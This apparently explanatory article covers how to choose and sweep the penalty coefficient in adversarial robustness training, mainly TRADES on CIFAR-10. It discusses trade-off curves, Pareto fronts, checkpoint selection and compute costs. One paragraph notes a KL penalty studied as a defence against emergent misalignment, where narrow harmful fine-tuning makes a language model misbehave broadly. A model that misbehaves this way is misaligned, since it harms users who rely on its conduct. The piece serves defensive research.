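# Choosing the weight of a robustness penalty: coefficient sweeps, trade-off points and their limits

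## What the penalty coefficient controls

A robustness penalty is an extra term in a machine-learning model's training loss. Engineers add it so that the model keeps giving good answers when someone tampers with its inputs, or so that further training does not undo its safe behaviour. The penalty coefficient multiplies this term, which sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss, the measure of mistakes on the task itself. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise the total of the two.

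A coefficient of zero removes the penalty, leaving ordinary training. As the coefficient grows, models usually become harder to fool but somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Researchers commonly choose a value by running a sweep. They train one model at each of several values, holding everything else fixed, then plot ordinary performance against robustness and pick a point on the trade-off curve. The clearest examples come from image classification, and the safety training of language models uses penalties that are similar in form.

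### Adversarial examples and three kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In images, the change is often too small to see. Researchers limit its size with a perturbation radius, ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets an attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The inputs within ε of an image form its ε-ball.

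Ordinary training lowers the average loss L(x, y; θ) over the data, where x is an input, y its label and θ the weights. Adversarial training, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write it, replaces each loss by the worst one that an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Engineers approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD moves the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, projects it back into the ε-ball if it has left, and repeats, typically ten or twenty times. The optimizer then updates the weights once to lower the loss on the altered image.

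Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it depends heavily on which attack is used. One published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 84.92% keeps 61.06% under a single-step attack, 56.61% under a twenty-step attack and 53.08% under AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with a proof that no change up to a stated size, called the radius, can alter the answer. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes such certificates from empirical defences, which are supported only by tests against the attacks people happened to try. Because a certificate covers every attack within the radius, certified accuracy can never exceed robust accuracy for the same model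 and radius, and robust accuracy is normally lower than clean accuracy.

### Three objectives

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity. A classifier's robust error, the share of inputs on which some perturbation within ε produces a mistake, equals its natural error plus its boundary error. The natural error is the share it gets wrong anyway. The boundary error is the share it gets right but which lies within ε of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

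clean loss(x, y) + β · max over x′ in the ε-ball of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Here p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for x, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The label y appears only in the clean loss, so the penalty is small whenever the outputs on x and x′ agree, even if both are wrong.

The original paper writes 1/λ instead of the β in the formula above, and uses a general loss between the two outputs instead of KL. In the accompanying code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues call the coefficient beta, suggest values from 1 to 10, and note that a larger beta makes models more robust but less accurate. Later papers, such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) and *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), present the penalty as a KL divergence.

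A more direct recipe mixes the clean loss with the worst-case loss from adversarial training:

(1 − λ) · clean loss + λ · adversarial loss

In this formula a larger λ means more robustness, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' notation it means less. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives both losses a weight of 0.5. At λ = 1 the model trains only on perturbed images, and *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) reports a significant drop in clean accuracy at that setting. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that with such a loss, engineers must fix λ before training and retrain from scratch if they later want a different balance. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, so each extra point on a trade-off curve requires another long training run.

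The penalty most familiar from language models concerns drift:

task loss + β · KL( model ‖ reference model )

The reference model is a frozen earlier version of the model in training, and the penalty keeps the new output probabilities close to the old ones. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) examines this penalty as a defence against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave much more widely. The penalty suppresses this effect, but it also significantly hinders the learning of harmless tasks that differ from what the model would already have done. Neither result is surprising, because the penalty measures distance from the reference model, not safety. If the reference model is unsafe in some respect, the penalty does not discourage the new model from remaining so.

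### Converting one coefficient into another

Dividing the mixture by (1 − λ) leaves its minimum in the same place and turns it into a clean loss plus a multiple of the adversarial loss. The multiple is

β = λ / (1 − λ), or in the other direction λ = β / (1 + β).

So λ = 0.3 gives a ratio of about 0.43, λ = 0.5 gives 1, and λ = 0.9 gives 9. Dividing by 1 − λ also multiplies every gradient by 1/(1 − λ). With plain gradient descent, the two forms give the same training run only if the engineer lowers the learning rate by the same factor.

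This conversion holds for a single pair of losses. It does not turn a mixture weight into a TRADES coefficient, because the two weights multiply different quantities. Suppose a two-class model gives the right class a probability of 0.9, and an attack lowers it to 0.6. With natural logarithms, the adversarial loss on that image is 0.51. The divergence KL(clean ‖ perturbed) is 0.23, and KL(perturbed ‖ clean), which Zhang and colleagues' formulation also permits, is 0.31. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Tack, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, to compare a model's outputs on two separately attacked versions of the same image. For outputs of 0.9 and 0.6, this divergence is 0.06. With a coefficient of 1 on each, the adversarial loss would therefore add about eight times as much to the total loss as the Jensen–Shannon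 term. Even with the same penalty, a coefficient may not transfer between networks. Tack and colleagues set theirs to 1.0 in most experiments, but to 2.0 when they combined the penalty with TRADES or MART, a similar method, on a larger network.

The objectives also behave differently as their coefficients grow without limit. The mixture approaches pure adversarial training, which still depends on the labels. But the TRADES penalty is exactly zero for a model that gives the same output for every input, so the TRADES objective comes to favour a useless classifier.

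### What the coefficient prices

A problem with one weight θ shows what the number means. Let the task loss be θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and let the penalty be (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. Training then minimises

θ² + β(θ − 1)².

The derivative, 2θ + 2β(θ − 1), is zero at θ = β/(1 + β).

| β | θ at the solution | Task loss θ² | Penalty (θ − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.008 | 0.826 |
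| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.826 | 0.008 |

At the solution, β is the ratio of the increase in task loss to the decrease in the penalty for a small change in θ. For example, raising θ by 0.001 from the β = 10 solution increases the task loss by about 0.0018 and reduces the penalty by about 0.00018, a ratio of ten to one. If the ratio were anything other than β, a small move in one direction or the other would lower the total loss, and θ would not yet be at the minimum. β does not measure the penalty's share of the final loss. At β = 10 the weighted penalty is only one eleventh of the total, because training has pushed the penalty down so far. The coefficient also depends on how the penalty is scaled. If the penalty were written as 100(θ − 1)², a coefficient of 0.1 would give the same solution.

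The coefficient β sets an exchange rate between losses, so β = 6 does not mean that one point of robustness is worth six points of accuracy. Accuracy counts right answers, while the loss depends on the probability given to the correct class. In a two-class problem, lowering that probability from 0.51 to 0.49 makes a right answer wrong but hardly changes the loss, while lowering it from 0.99 to 0.60 adds about 0.5 to the loss and leaves the answer right. The exchange rate also applies to training losses at an exact minimum, whereas accuracies are measured on test data after a training run that stops near a minimum at best.

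A CIFAR-10 sweep by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough check of how the trade-off changes with β. By their identity, clean accuracy minus robust accuracy equals the boundary error, for which the penalty is a surrogate. Between β = 0.1 and 0.2, clean accuracy fell by 0.14 points for each point of boundary error removed. It fell by 0.34 points between 1 and 2, and by 0.75 between 4 and 5. The loss per point rises with β, as it should, but less than proportionally. From the lowest of these intervals to the highest, β grew about thirtyfold and the loss less than sixfold.

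### The radius as a second control

Like the coefficient, the training radius ε moves a model along the trade-off (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*). At ε = 0, adversarial training is ordinary training. At a very large ε, any input counts as a permitted perturbation of any other, and the best a classifier can do is predict the most frequent label every time. Between these extremes, Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy declined as ε grew.

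The penalty coefficient and the training radius need not trade clean accuracy for robustness at the same rate. One variant of ReBAT, a training method for CIFAR-10, raises the radius to 10/255 partway through training. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that the larger radius cut clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% but raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 50.72% to 50.91%. A sweep of the coefficient alone would not have revealed this poor trade-off.

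The training radius and the evaluation radius are separate choices. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a single trained network scores 92.08% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 80.44% at a radius of 2/255 and 43.45% at 8/255. A robust accuracy therefore means little without its radius. A sweep over the training radius has to keep the evaluation radius fixed.

Faghri and colleagues avoid choosing ε in one special case, where the model can separate the training data perfectly. Among the classifiers that get every training point right, they look for the one that tolerates the largest perturbation. For linear models, this is the maximum-margin classifier. Allowing some errors brings back the trade-off.

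### Dominated settings and the Pareto front

After a sweep, dominated settings can be ruled out without judging how much robustness is worth. A setting is dominated when another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining settings form the Pareto front.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained TRADES models on CIFAR-10 at three coefficients. With β = 1, clean accuracy was 84.96% and robust accuracy under a ten-step attack was 43.66%. The corresponding figures were 85.55% and 46.63% with β = 3, and 84.46% and 48.58% with β = 6. The β = 1 model is dominated because the β = 3 model is better on both measures. The β = 3 and β = 6 models form the Pareto front among the three, since moving from β = 3 to β = 6 gains about two points of robust accuracy but loses about one point of clean accuracy.

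The front depends on which models have been trained. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. With dropout, β = 3 moved to (86.43, 49.01) and β = 6 to (84.69, 52.32). The new β = 3 model dominates all three of the old ones, and the improvement came from dropout, which the original sweep had held fixed. A sweep can also miss points because minimising a weighted sum cannot reach parts of a front that curve inward.

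### Is the trade-off inherent?

Researchers disagree about whether robustness must reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which it must. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are each weakly correlated with it. Averaging the weak features gives a clean accuracy above 99%, but an attacker with a small ε can shift all of them at once and reverse their average. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this problem has at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data it trains on. A classifier that relies only on the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

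Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a line is cut into strips of width ε and the labels alternate from strip to strip. The perfect classifier has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each.

In both constructions, the perturbation is large enough to move an input into the other class's region. Yang and colleagues tested whether this is also true of real images. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in the colour value that changes most, while ε is usually 0.031. SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, had the smallest gap of their four datasets, but it was still three times ε after they excluded three duplicate or noisy examples. They also proved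 that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to radius r, and they concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

That proof shows that a classifier exists, but not that training will find it. The classifier in the proof assigns each input to the nearest class, which requires knowing where the classes lie, even for images nobody has collected. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed that even where a perfect classifier exists, networks may get their accuracy from brittle features and lose it when robust training removes those features. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Overlapping classes force a trade-off. The classes in standard image datasets don't seem to overlap at the usual radii, but trained networks still show a trade-off. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining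 loss of accuracy to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and 83.51% of clean test images.

Newer work mostly supports the view that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy depends on method and data. For two-class problems in which the classifier may take any shape, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that the decision boundary of the best robust classifier stays within a constant times √ε of the ideal boundary, or a constant times ε where the ideal boundary is smooth. Their version for finite data needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the result is of little use for a network trained on 50,000 images. Wang, Ye and colleagues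 (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that weakening the attack on training images near the decision boundary improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robustness, which suggests that part of the usual loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. Extra unlabelled data can also improve the trade-off, according to the review of earlier methods in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026). However, *FrameShield* (2025), on detecting anomalies in video, still calls the trade-off intrinsic to robust optimisation.

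A single sweep cannot settle the dispute, which is about the data, the network and the training method, because it holds all three fixed. Yang and colleagues tested the same TRADES coefficients with two networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With the smaller network, raising the coefficient β from 1 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 99.26% to 97.54%, and robust accuracy, from 96.60% to 93.68%. With the larger network, the same change raised robust accuracy from 98.10% to 98.73% and left clean accuracy at just under 99.6%.

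## Designing the sweep

A sweep tests one network, one dataset and one training method, and its design starts with a written question about them. A sweep can answer "Which β gives the highest robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 while clean accuracy stays above 80%?", but "What is the best β for CIFAR-10?" is too vague. The next decisions are, in order, the measures, the division of the data, the range and spacing of the β values, the settings to hold fixed or retune, the rule for stopping training, and how to record every run. It is best to make all of these decisions before the first result arrives, because later choices can favour a value that already looks good.

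In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) trained TRADES models on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β. They used ResNet10, a small network with 4.9 million weights, and attacked each model at a radius of 8/255, once with a single-step attack and once with twenty steps of PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, single-step | Robust accuracy, 20-step |
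|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.64% | 41.12% | 16.52% |
| 0.5 | 84.00% | 46.16% | 34.40% |
| 1 | 83.69% | 45.61% | 35.27% |
| 3 | 80.20% | 49.84% | 42.53% |
| 5 | 78.39% | 50.22% | 44.40% |
| 7 | 76.74% | 50.05% | 45.04% |
| 9 | 75.61% | 50.06% | 45.38% |
| 11 | 74.46% | 49.39% | 44.86% |
| 13 | 73.46% | 49.18% | 45.09% |
| 15 | 72.80% | 48.85% | 44.80% |

Ma and colleagues chose β = 9 because it gave the highest accuracy under the twenty-step attack. Someone who needed at least 80% clean accuracy would have chosen β = 3 from the same table, and someone who had measured only the single-step attack would have chosen β = 5. The list of measures therefore has to include the attack, its number of steps and its radius.

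### Three sets of data

An engineer fits the weights on the training set, uses the selection set to choose the coefficient, learning rate, checkpoint and any other settings, and leaves the final test set untouched until all those choices are made. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images but no selection set, so the engineer has to hold back some of the training images. Ma and colleagues mention no separate selection set. If they chose β = 9 on the test images, the 45.38% is probably a little too high.

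In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that comes already divided into training, validation and test sets. They compared settings on the validation set only. Small datasets leave fewer images for validation. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of robust fine-tuning, includes a set of aerial photographs with 1,428 images for training, 252 for validation and 420 for the final test. With 252 images, one changed answer moves accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

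The penalised loss is a poor measure for comparing coefficients, even on the right data, because it changes with the coefficient. Suppose a model has a clean loss of 0.5 and a KL penalty of 0.2. Its total loss is 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 1.7 at β = 6. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* ranks trials by their loss on selection data, which is reasonable because its search keeps β fixed. A sweep over β has to compare accuracies or another measure that does not contain β.

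### Range and spacing

Sweeps usually space coefficients by a constant factor, as in 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, where each value is about three times the one before. One reason is that the right coefficient depends on the penalty's scale, and before the first run an engineer may not know the right value to within a factor of ten. Five values spaced this way cover a hundredfold range. Spacing five values evenly from 0.01 to 1 would put only one of them below 0.25.

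The other reason is that a coefficient's effect depends on its ratio to the weight on the ordinary loss. In the one-weight example above, where the solution is θ = β/(1 + β), raising β from 0.1 to 1 moves θ from 0.09 to 0.50. Adding the same 0.9 to β = 10 moves θ only from 0.909 to 0.916.

Ma and colleagues spaced most of their β values evenly, in steps of two. In their table, robust accuracy under the twenty-step attack differs by no more than one point across the six runs from β = 5 to β = 15, but it rises by almost 18 points between β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, with no run in between. The values 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 30 would have covered a wider range with six runs instead of ten.

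In a sweep over a mixture weight λ between 0 and 1, the ratio λ/(1 − λ) should increase by a roughly constant factor at each step. Ratios of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 correspond to λ = 0.09, 0.23, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.91.

The sweep also needs a separate run at zero, because repeatedly dividing by three never reaches it. This run provides the baseline for measuring how much the penalty reduces accuracy. In the ResNet10 sweep, clean accuracy fell by nine points between β = 0.1 and β = 9, but without a run at zero we can't tell how much the penalty had already reduced it at 0.1. Ma and colleagues did make this comparison for a larger network, ResNet34, whose clean accuracy was 92.88% with ordinary training and 79.70% with β = 9, a loss of 13 points. For a fair comparison, the run at zero needs the same code, schedule and data augmentation as the others.

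The range should extend up to a value at which training visibly fails. A failed run confirms that the coefficient has an effect, which a bug can prevent, and shows how far the chosen value is from collapse. With TRADES, one likely failure is the useless classifier mentioned earlier, which gives the same output for every image. It is easy to recognise because clean and robust accuracy both equal the share of images in the chosen class. Very large coefficients can also make the weights overflow numerically, which Teymourian and colleagues mention as a risk with ELLE, a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each image. The ResNet10 sweep ended before any run failed. Its best value, β = 9, lies inside the range, but the curve is so flat near its peak that 9 may have beaten 7 and 13 by chance.

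A sweep is unfinished if the best value lies at the edge of its range. Teymourian and colleagues tried six coefficients for ELLE, from 1,000 to 20,000. On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy both fell with every increase, so the best value was 1,000, the lowest they tried and ELLE's default. A lower value, such as 300 or 100, might have done better. In the same sweep on PathMNIST, the MedMNIST set of tissue images, clean accuracy peaked at 4,000 and robust accuracy at 16,000.

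Sweeping a narrow range can also make it look as if a method won't work at any coefficient. GradAlign penalises a model when the gradient of its loss at an image points in a different direction from the gradient at a noisy copy. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Robust accuracy never exceeded 8.65%, and they concluded that the problem was much more fundamental than poor tuning. They may well be right, but the five values span only a factor of five, and clean accuracy jumped between 10% and 73% without any pattern, so we can infer little from the sweep about how a coefficient of 0.02 or 5 would perform.

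### Inherited values

Many experiments with TRADES use a coefficient that nobody tuned for the data at hand.

| Work | β | Where the value came from | Where it was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 9 | Their sweep with ResNet10 on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including larger networks |
| Teymourian and colleagues | 6 | The 2019 TRADES authors' advice for CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and medical images |
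| Mouton and colleagues | 5 | No reason given | Five sets of medical images |
| *A Guide to Robust Generalization* | 1 | Parity with a method that has no coefficient | Six small image datasets |

Teymourian and colleagues' results suggest that a penalty weight that works on one dataset can fail on another. With β = 6 on CIFAR-10, TRADES was about as robust as ordinary ten-step adversarial training. On PathMNIST, it still worked with PreActResNet-18, which reached 75.25% clean accuracy and 48.28% under AutoAttack. With ResNet-18 and SENet-18, it scored 18.64% on clean images and under every attack in all three runs, the same score as a model that always predicts the most common class. Ten-step adversarial training of the same ResNet-18 reached 76.63% clean accuracy and 48.41% under AutoAttack, so robust training was possible with that network and dataset.

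Nobody swept β in that experiment, so it is only a suspected cause of the collapse. Runs at β = 1 and β = 2 would have helped a lot to show whether it was responsible. Mouton and colleagues trained TRADES on PathMNIST with a similar β of 5 and had no collapse, though they used a different network and half the radius. Teymourian and colleagues did adjust another inherited coefficient, the penalty weight in NuAT, a single-step method. Its default of 4 suits datasets with about ten classes, but training collapsed on datasets with more classes, so they lowered it to 1.

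Ma and colleagues reused their CIFAR-10 value of β = 9 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, and moved from ResNet10 to a network with five times as many weights. They considered further tuning unnecessary because they were presenting a new kind of robustness, not competing for the best score. That is a fair reason, but their CIFAR-100 figures for TRADES therefore describe β = 9 and not the method at its best. They could not get reasonable robustness from TRADES at all against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall distance between the original and altered images instead of the largest change to any one colour value. They suspected that the inherited β was the cause and left TRADES out of that comparison.

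*A Guide to Robust Generalization* fixes β at 1 for a different reason. Its benchmark compares TRADES with plain adversarial training, which has no coefficient to tune, so tuning β would have given TRADES an extra chance to do well. TRADES still did better overall. Fixing β is sensible for comparing two losses, but it gives no reason to train with β = 1. In the ResNet10 sweep, the model trained with β = 1 was ten points less robust than the one trained with the best value.

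An inherited value makes a good centre for a new sweep. Even three runs, at a third of the value, the value itself and three times the value, would expose a collapse like the one on PathMNIST.

### What to hold fixed and what to retune

Training settings that seem unrelated to the penalty can matter more than its coefficient. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared basic training settings on CIFAR-10 and found that published methods used very inconsistent ones. A slightly different weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. In the ResNet10 sweep, by comparison, the robust accuracies for β = 3 to β = 15 are all within three points of each other. If two runs differ in both weight decay and β, the difference in their results may come mostly from weight decay.

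The same problem affects comparisons between papers. Ma and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0002 and Teymourian and colleagues used 0.0005, so a difference between their TRADES results may not be due to their different values of β.

Holding everything else fixed avoids the confusion but can still favour some coefficients. A larger β usually makes the gradients of the total loss larger, so a learning rate that suits β = 1 may be too high for β = 10, and the sweep then understates what β = 10 could achieve. Retuning the learning rate at every value removes that handicap, but the sweep then measures how well each coefficient can do rather than what the coefficient does under one recipe. Both are legitimate aims, provided the report states which one the sweep serves. A compromise that takes fewer runs is to hold the learning rate fixed, then repeat the runs at the two ends of the range with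 a lower and a higher rate. If the ends improve noticeably, the fixed rate was distorting the curve. Searching over several settings jointly takes more runs.

Anyone who retunes for each coefficient has to give each one the same tuning effort. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* describes two ways to do this, an equal number of trials or equal computing time. It uses equal time, with 140 minutes of search for each configuration, because its largest networks had almost twenty times as many weights as its smallest. In a sweep on one network, the two methods are nearly equivalent for positive β, since a run takes the same time at each value. An equal number of trials is fairer when the sweep includes β = 0, because runs there need no attacks and take about a tenth of the time. Equal time would therefore give the baseline about ten times as many trials as any other coefficient.

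### Which checkpoint counts

A training run produces a different model at each point where it could be stopped. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images can peak and then fall while the model continues to improve on its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter documented this problem, called robust overfitting, in 2020. Pang and colleagues report from earlier benchmarks that most proposed improvements to adversarial training help less than simply stopping early.

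Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, recorded a similar rise and fall in fine-tuning without adversarial training. They adapted a large pretrained image model to Caltech256, a set of object photographs, and attacked it at a radius of 1/255 as training went on. Accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. They caught the peak because they tested every 50 steps early on. But they attacked test images, so choosing step 400 from their curve would mean selecting a checkpoint on the final test set.

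Runs with different coefficients may overfit at different speeds. If every run lasts 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and the engineer keeps the last model each time, a coefficient that merely delays overfitting will look like one that improves robustness. A common remedy is to attack the selection set after every epoch and keep the model with the highest robust accuracy. Mouton and colleagues used an attacked validation set in this way to decide when to stop training. The same rule has to apply at every coefficient. Reporting the last model's score next to the best one's also helps, because the gap shows how much the run overfit.

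The attack used to select checkpoints needs several steps, especially if training uses only one. Single-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks vanishes, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under the single-step attack rises sharply. Teymourian and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 this way on PathMNIST and got 80.81% accuracy under the single-step attack but 0.42% under AutoAttack. Selecting checkpoints by single-step accuracy would have favoured models that had overfitted in this way.

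### What a sweep costs

In ordinary training, each update takes one pass through the network and back. Ten-step adversarial training takes ten more to construct the altered images, which is why it costs roughly ten times as much. A sweep of seven coefficients with three seeds each then costs

7 × 3 × 10 = 210 ordinary training runs.

If an ordinary run takes one hour on one GPU, the sweep takes 210 hours, or almost nine days. If one of the seven values is zero, its three runs need no attacks and the total drops to 183 hours. Each value added to extend the range takes another 30 hours. Trying four learning rates at every coefficient raises the total from 210 hours to 840.

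Mouton and colleagues tried four learning rates, four batch sizes and two training lengths for ordinary models, or 32 runs per dataset. The same grid with ten-step attacks would have taken as much compute as 320 ordinary runs, so for some datasets they reduced it, to as few as 12 configurations. They kept β at 5 throughout, so their robust models were well tuned at only one point on the trade-off curve. At that setting, robust training on PathMNIST lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, from 88.55% to 76.08%. A smaller coefficient might have lowered it less. Sweeping seven coefficients with even the reduced grid of 12 would have taken as much compute as 840 ordinary runs per dataset.

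Sweeping in two passes often takes less compute. A first pass with one seed at 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 takes the compute of 41 ordinary runs and shows which range to search more closely. Testing three closely spaced values in that range, with three seeds each, takes another 90. The total of 131 is well below 210, although a single unlucky seed in the first pass can lead to searching the wrong range in the second. Sweeping on a smaller network saves more compute, but the resulting coefficient may not suit the larger one.

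The budget should also allow for runs that never appear in the results. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* took about seven GPU-years, six of which went to prototypes, ablation studies and early results.

### Recording every run

Each run, including failed ones, needs its own entry with the coefficient, the seed, all other settings, the checkpoint kept and every measure. Averages can't replace these entries. For TRADES on PathMNIST with a fourth network, WideResNet-28, Teymourian and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 56.96%, plus or minus 27.11, over three seeds. Two runs near 76% and one collapsed run at 18.64% would give almost the same figures. If that is what happened, no model scored near 57%, and the useful finding is that β = 6 was close to the point of failure. Their configurations and seeds are public, so others can rerun the experiment and check.

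### A checklist for reviewers

- Does the paper state the question and the rule for choosing a value, and did the authors fix both before seeing results?
- Does every robust accuracy come with its attack, number of steps and radius?
- Which images did the authors use to choose the coefficient, the learning rate and the checkpoint? Did they keep the final test set out of all three choices?
- Does the paper list every coefficient tried? Is zero among them, do the values follow a constant factor, and does the largest one make training fail?
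- Does the chosen value lie inside the range? If it lies at the edge, did the authors extend the range?
- If the coefficient comes from earlier work, did that work use the same penalty formula, dataset, network, radius and type of attack?
- Are weight decay, learning-rate schedule, batch size, training length and augmentation the same at every coefficient? If the authors retuned any of them, did each coefficient get the same number of trials?
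- Did one checkpoint rule apply to all runs, and did it rely on a multi-step attack?
- Does the paper give results for each seed, including runs that collapsed?
- How much computing did the whole project take, including the runs left out of the paper?

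## Picking one setting from the results

Once the dominated settings are removed, a sweep usually leaves several candidates, each more robust and less accurate than the one before. Picking one requires a rule for how much accuracy to give up, and common rules can lead to very different coefficients from the same results.

### A sweep measured by average certified radius

Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, trained CIFAR-10 models at thirteen values of β and certified them with randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and answers with the class that wins the most votes. If the winner has a large share of the votes, a small change to the image cannot overturn the result, and a formula turns that share into a radius. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,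 the formula is

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is a cautious lower estimate of the winner's share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. At σ = 0.60, a share of 0.90 certifies a radius of 0.77 and a share of 0.99 certifies 1.40. If p is 0.5 or less, the classifier abstains. Because p comes from a sample of votes, a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which researchers commonly set at 0.1%.

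The average certified radius is the mean of these radii over all test images, counting zero for every image the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. For example, three correctly classified images with radii of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 and one misclassified image give an average of 0.6. The average therefore partly reflects clean accuracy, since every mistake counts as zero.

Nandi and colleagues report one average for ℓ1 changes, which have a limit on their sum across all colour values, and one for ℓ2 changes, which have a limit on the overall distance from the original image. They trained on images with a mixture of Gaussian and uniform noise. Their penalty is the sum of two KL divergences, which keep the outputs under this mixture close to the outputs under each type of noise alone. The sweep used 500 test images.

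| β | Clean accuracy | Average ℓ1 radius | Average ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% | 0.601 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 60.4% | 0.743 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 59.0% | 0.776 | 0.734 |
| 4 | 58.2% | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| 6 | 55.2% | 0.773 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 52.6% | 0.771 | 0.749 |
| 10 | 55.2% | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| 12 | 55.4% | 0.766 | 0.750 |
| 14 | 54.6% | 0.770 | 0.749 |
| 16 | 52.0% | 0.758 | 0.737 |
| 18 | 50.8% | 0.769 | 0.753 |
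| 20 | 51.6% | 0.765 | 0.751 |
| 24 | 9.4% | 0.215 | 0.215 |

Most of the gain in radius comes between β = 0 and β = 3. After that, both radii stay almost flat while clean accuracy slowly falls, until training fails at β = 24. The failed model almost certainly gave every image the same class, whatever the noise. Its average radius is 0.215 with wrong answers counted as zero, and its accuracy is 0.094, so its average radius on the images it got right is 0.215 / 0.094 = 2.29. That is the largest radius that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify at σ = 0.60.

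If clean accuracy and the ℓ1 radius are the only measures, β = 4 dominates every larger value, and the Pareto front is β = 0, 2, 3 and 4. If the ℓ2 radius replaces the ℓ1 radius, β = 6, 12 and 18 join the front, but none of them improves on β = 4 by more than 0.004.

### What each rule picks

| Rule | Exact version used here | Pick for ℓ1 | Pick for ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest robustness | Largest average radius | 4 | 18 |
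| Floor on clean accuracy | Largest radius among models with at least 60% clean accuracy | 2 | 2 |
| Highest weighted score | Largest sum of clean accuracy, as a fraction, and radius | 3 | 4 |
| Top right corner | Shortest distance to the corner of a square plot that just fits the twelve working models | 2 | 2 |
| Knee | Point of the front farthest from a straight line between its two ends | 2 | 2 |
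| Smallest value near the knee | Smallest β with a radius no more than 2% below the knee's | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest expected cost | Smallest average cost, given a cost for each kind of error | Not computable | Not computable |

Choosing the setting with the highest robustness works badly when robustness plateaus. For the ℓ2 radius, this means choosing β = 18 over β = 4 for a gain of 0.004, or about half a percent. Clean accuracy is 7.4 points lower at β = 18, which is 37 fewer correct answers on 500 images. When radius differences are this small, chance may well decide which run has the largest radius.

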